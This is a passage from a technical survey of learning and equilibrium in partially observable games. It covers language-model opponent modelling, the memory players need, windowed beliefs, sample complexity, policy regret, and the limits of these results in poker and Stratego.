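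The remedy uses two models. One reads the past negotiations and imitates the opponent. The other proposes five strategies, plays each against the imitation to the end of the negotiation, and chooses the one that did best. The loss from an imperfect imitation is at most proportional to the sum of its errors over the opponent's turns. The imitating model is also instructed to expect a favourable answer when it is unsure, so the player tries things it has not tried before. This optimism is a substitute for calculating the value of information, as a Bayes-optimal player would. Across three other language models and four bargaining roles, the method had the largest average gain in 11 of 12 comparisons, although with ten runs each the margins were sometimes smaller than the statistical errors.

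In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an explicit belief over opponent styles, such as "greedy" or "conservative" in goofspiel. The belief starts uniform, like the uninformed policy's prior. The model is also told what an equilibrium policy would do, and can depart from it if the belief justifies this. Their goofspiel uses the same five bidding cards as the 2022 experiment, but past bids are visible, so the opponent is easier to identify.

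| Player in goofspiel | Average payoff per game against six styles |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy alone | 1.08 |
| Language model alone | 1.44 |
| Language model with opponent belief | 2.05 |
| Full system | 2.74 |

Removing the belief from the full system lowered its payoff by 0.97 in goofspiel, but by only 0.13 in Leduc hold'em and 0.06 in liar's dice, where the styles were harder to tell apart and the system mistook one for another. In Leduc it classified a wildly aggressive player as moderately aggressive but still won, because similar play works against both.

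Chen and colleagues also changed the opponent's style after 20 of the 40 games. A belief that weighs all evidence equally adapts slowly to such a change. If each greedy game doubles the odds on "greedy", 20 games raise them to about a million to one, and 20 conservative games only bring them back to where they started. The system therefore gives 15% of the weight to a separate belief formed from the last ten games. In goofspiel, where the opponent turned from greedy to conservative, it won 298 points, while a version with plain Bayesian updating won 57. The prior was at fault rather than Bayes' rule, because it assumed that opponents never change. A prior that allowed for a switch would have let the belief move faster. In liar's dice, the equilibrium policy, which does not adapt, beat every adaptive version.

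## 2011 to 2026: how much of the history has to be kept

Giving extra weight to the last ten games helped the language-model player in goofspiel because its opponent had changed style. A player could go further and forget the older games altogether. Recurrent networks and windows of recent observations both discard part of the history. Theorists have found conditions under which a player loses little by doing so, and games in which a player needs an impractically large memory.

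### Games that need enormous memory

Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, studied games with no fixed end in which player 1 tries to reach a target state and player 2 tries to stop it. They asked when player 1 can reach the target with probability 1, or with positive probability, whatever player 2 does. In their work, a belief is the set of states the game might be in, without probabilities.

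In their first example, player 2 secretly starts the game in one of two states, and player 1 sees nothing until it wins. This is like a search in which player 2 hides a coin in the left or the right box, and searching the correct box finds it half the time. After a failed search, both boxes are still possible. So a player who remembers only which boxes are possible and never randomises will search the same box forever, and player 2 can hide the coin in the other one. Alternating between the boxes finds the coin with probability 1, but player 1 must then remember which box it searched last.

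That takes one extra bit of memory, but a player who can't randomise needs more when it has to be unpredictable. Suppose chance shows player 1 a random sequence of n lefts and rights that player 2 can't see. For the next n steps both players name a side, and player 1 stays in the game only while the two names match. If player 1 always named the same sequence, player 2 could name the opposite. If player 1 repeats the hidden sequence, then whatever player 2 does, one of the 2ⁿ possible sequences keeps player 1 in the game, so it always has some chance of success. Player 1 has to remember the whole sequence, which for ten steps means telling 1,024 cases apart.

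Chatterjee and Doyen's hardest games require player 1 to build up several stocks of histories that player 2 cannot tell apart. Each addition to one stock halves all the stocks built before it, so the first has to be by far the largest. Player 1 needs 2 histories with one stock, 8 with two, 2,048 with three and a 620-digit number with four, even though it sees the whole state. If player 1 may randomise, it can win the same games without memory.

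Randomising helps less when both players have partial observations and a player can't see which action its own randomising produced. Earlier work claimed that exponential memory was enough in this case, but Chatterjee and Doyen showed that it is not. If players do see their own actions, as in the observation histories used here, a player who can win with probability 1 can do so by remembering only the set of possible states.

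These results concern certain or possible victory. There is no general way to calculate how much memory a player needs to get the highest average return. If there were, we could try every policy of that size and decide whether a lone player can reach a given value in any POMDP without a fixed end, which no algorithm can do.

### When old observations stop mattering

In many games, though, old information goes out of date. Engineers call the rule that updates a belief a filter. A filter is stable if two players who start with different beliefs end up with nearly the same belief after taking the same actions and seeing the same observations. A player can then forget what happened before those observations with little loss.

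Suppose the item in the peeking game switches between rock and scissors with probability 0.2 before each reading. If a player believes the item is rock with probability b, the possible switch changes that probability to 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b, and the player then applies Bayes' rule to the reading. Two players start with beliefs 0.9 and 0.1 and see the same three readings.

| Reading | First player's belief in rock | Second player's belief in rock | Gap |
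|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "Rock" | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| "Scissors" | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| "Rock" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

(The gaps come from unrounded beliefs.)

Each reading raises or lowers both players' log odds by log 4, so the distance between their log odds stays the same. Each possible switch shrinks that distance by at least 40%. A player who remembers only the last ten readings, and assumes even odds before them, therefore ends up within 0.004 of the belief they would have had with the full history.

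In the original game the item never switches, so the distance never shrinks. After one "rock" and one "scissors" the two players are back at 0.9 and 0.1, as they would be after a thousand of each.

### Windows in games

A player in a game also has to allow for opponents who remember more than it does. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, limit how much such an opponent can gain. They assume that each shared action and observation multiplies the gap between any two beliefs by at most 1 − ρ, for some fixed ρ above 0. They then replace the game with one in which the state is each player's last m observations and the actions between them. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the game has H steps, an equilibrium of the smaller game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. No player can gain more than

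8H²(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹

by switching to another policy, even one that uses the whole history.

The window this formula requires depends heavily on how often the item switches. If it switches with probability 0.2, the largest ρ that works is 1/16. Keeping the possible gain below 0.1 in a 20-step game whose beliefs contract at that rate would take a window of 162 observations, far longer than the game. If it switches with probability 0.4, the largest ρ is 0.83 and a window of seven is enough.

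The assumption fails at a switching probability of 0.1, the rate at which the moving tiger changed sides in the earlier network experiments. Two players with beliefs 0 and 0.1 who both read "rock" move to 0.31 and 0.47, so one reading widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.16. The effect of old readings still fades over many steps, because the distance between the logarithms shrinks at every step. The assumption is therefore stricter than necessary, and a short window may work well even where the formula gives no guarantee.

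Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, cover games that never end, with a discount factor δ. Each player keeps the last ℓ pieces of public information and the last ℓ pieces of its own private information. Besides a technical condition on how information arrives, they assume that:

- the public belief depends only on public events, and is the same whatever policies the players use;
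- a public belief calculated from the window alone is wrong by at most f(ℓ);
- private information older than the window changes the probabilities of the next public event by at most g(ℓ);
- a player's belief about the state and the others' recent private information, calculated from its windows, is wrong by at most f′(ℓ).

All three errors must go to zero as ℓ grows. If no reward is larger than r in size, the most a player can gain by leaving the equilibrium of the truncated game is

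2r/(1 − δ)² × [4f(ℓ) + f′(ℓ) + 4δg(ℓ)].

In their example, one player's actions influence a hidden state, and everybody sees the same noisy signal of it. The other players have private states, but these are redrawn at random at every step, so they don't persist. The errors f and f′ are then α^ℓ, where ℓ is the window length, and g is 0. Here α is the largest difference between the next-state probabilities from two hidden states, multiplied by the largest factor by which a signal's probability can vary from one state to another, and it must be below 1. With 80% accurate signals, a state that switches with probability 0.2 gives α = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is too high, and one that switches with probability 0.4 gives α = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

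With α = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and r = 1, the limit on the gain is 1,000 × 0.8ˡ for a window of length l. Returns lie between −10 and 10, so no player could gain more than 20, and the formula gives a tighter limit only when the window is at least 18. The limit falls below 0.1 at a window of 42.

The truncated game is finite, but it can still be far too big to solve. An action in it is a rule that assigns a move to every possible private window. With two moves and two possible private signals per step, a window of five gives 2³² rules, more than four billion, and a window of 18 gives a number with about 79,000 digits. Sang and Maheshwari have shown that the equilibrium of the truncated game would be good, but their result doesn't make that equilibrium possible to find.

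A player may also be able to ignore its private history and use only the public history. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) does this for games with very large populations, where each player responds to the distribution of the other players rather than to individuals. For example, an investor who knows the price history and their own current wealth can learn little more about the economy from their old trades. The paper's recurrent network takes only the shared observations as input, and it converged about ten times faster than methods that treat the rules of the game as unknown. The paper presents the assumption that private history can be ignored as a useful approximation and gives a counterexample to it.

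### Learning the game by playing it

So far the players have known the probabilities in the POSG tuple. A player who doesn't know them has to estimate them from play. In the worst case, when observations give no useful information about the state, this takes a number of games exponential in the length of the game, even with one player. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) excluded such games in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* by requiring that observations be "weakly revealing", and showed that a lone player can then learn from a polynomial number of games.

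In the simplest version of the condition, any two different beliefs about the state must give probabilities for the next observation that differ by at least some minimum margin. A peek in the peeking game satisfies it. Two beliefs that differ by 0.1 give probabilities of seeing "rock" that differ by 0.06.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) extended the result to several players. Only the players' combined observations have to reveal the state, so the peeking game would qualify even without peeks, because player 2 sees the item. The algorithm controls all the players. It keeps every model of the game that fits the past games nearly as well as the best one, rates each combination of plans by the most favourable of these models, and plays an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. The number of games needed to come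 within ε of an equilibrium grows as 1/ε² and polynomially with the size of the game. But the table has a row for every deterministic policy, so the algorithm is efficient in the number of games but not in computing time.

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin constructed games in which a learner that controls only one player, and sees only that player's observations, does much worse than equilibrium play for exponentially many games. This happens even though the players' combined observations reveal the state perfectly, the opponent always uses the same deterministic policy, and the learner knows that policy. It is missing only the observation probabilities. If the learner can watch a replay from the opponent's side after each game, its total shortfall from the return that equilibrium play guarantees grows only with the square root of the number of games. Even then, matching the best reply to the opponents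 it actually met can take exponentially long.

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, looked for algorithms that also save computing time. They found that the players' combined observations must be informative and that the players must share some information during play, for example by telling one another everything one step late. If only one of these conditions holds, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, whether the game is zero-sum or cooperative.

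Sharing information doesn't by itself shorten the history. Liu and Zhang proved that if players forget nothing, the number of cases to consider at step h is at least the number of joint observations times the number of joint actions, raised to the power h − 1. For two players with two actions and two observations each, that is nearly 69 billion by step 10. Liu and Zhang therefore keep only the recent part of the shared information, which works because informative observations make the older part matter less. The running time is then quasi-polynomial, which means its exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a size of 1,000, that is roughly 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an exponential method. Like Sang and Maheshwari, Liu and Zhang assume that the shared belief does not depend on the players' policies.

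In Jordan and Kamgarpour's method, the players share nothing. Each plays a batch of games with its current policy and some random moves, estimates how its own windows follow one another and what each action earns, and shifts its policy a little towards the best action. This reaches an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The method requires that each player moves its own state and that only the rewards connect the players. It also requires a single function, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's reward whenever that player alone changes something. Games in which all players earn the same reward have one. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave two-player zero-sum games to future work.

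### Regret against an opponent who reacts

Ordinary regret, as in CFR, compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by acting differently against the same opponent moves. This comparison makes little sense if the opponent would have reacted. For example, against the unforgiving player of the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 earns 14 by defecting for ten rounds. No other choices would have earned more against the moves the opponent actually made, so ordinary regret is zero. Always cooperating would have earned 30.

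*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) uses policy regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy, taking into account the response that policy would have provoked.

No learner can guarantee small policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the opponent always cooperates, a player 1 who never defects loses 2 points per round compared with always defecting. But if the opponent never forgives a defection, defecting even once as a test loses player 1 at least 2 points in every later round compared with always cooperating. If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, that loss is temporary, so the learner can run the test.

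Arora therefore assumes that the opponent responds only to the learner's last m policies, and responds similarly to similar policies. The learner must also be able to infer how the game works from its own observations over a few steps. This second condition is stricter than the one on combined observations, under which learning could take exponentially long. The learner chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable plausible model and repeats it for a block of games. It ignores the first m − 1 games of each block, while the opponent adjusts, and ends the block early if the results contradict the model.

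Over T games, policy regret grows roughly with the square root of T, so playing four times as many games about doubles the total regret. Arora proves that no method can achieve a slower growth rate, even if the state is visible and the opponent never reacts. A similar bound holds if the opponent's memory fades gradually instead of stopping at m. Choosing the policy for each block is still intractable in general.

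### Poker and Stratego

Most of these conditions fail in the games that made this field famous.

| Condition | Poker and Stratego | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old observations stop mattering | No | The deal, or the starting arrangement of pieces, matters until the end |
| The public belief is the same under all policies | No | What a bet or a move reveals depends on how often the player bluffs |
| The players' combined observations reveal the state | Yes | Each player sees its own cards or pieces |
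| Each player moves a separate state | No | Bets go into one pot, and pieces capture one another |

The third condition holds as strongly as possible, since Liu, Szepesvári and Jin show that one can write any game tree with perfect recall as a POSG whose combined observations reveal the state completely. The resulting guarantee is weak in practice because the number of games needed grows with the number of states, which is enormous in poker. Their paper also mentions poker as a game with replays, but in ordinary play folded hands are not revealed.

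No theorem here guarantees that a short window is enough, because the first condition fails. If the item in the peeking game never switches and player 1 has taken 15 free readings, the majority of all 15 is wrong 0.4% of the time, while the majority of the last three is wrong 10% of the time.

A window is only one kind of fixed-size memory. In the peeking game, the single number u summarises all 15 readings and never needs more space. A fixed-size memory needs to keep a running summary in a game like this, but the network has to learn what to put in it long before the information becomes useful. In Stratego, a piece that moves early can't be a bomb or the flag, and that is still true hundreds of moves later. Ataraxos records such facts separately instead of relying on its window of recent moves.

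The enormous memory that players need in Chatterjee and Doyen's games is not an obstacle in poker and Stratego, because players can randomise and those games end. No one has proved whether a recurrent state of a few hundred numbers is large enough for poker or Stratego.

Evidence about an opponent who keeps to one policy never goes out of date in any game, including those in which the state changes quickly. In the small card game with the honest and reversed players, a player 1 that has called once and found an honest opponent should fold to every later bet. If its window no longer includes that call, it returns to its prior, and if more than four hands are left it will call again and lose another coin.
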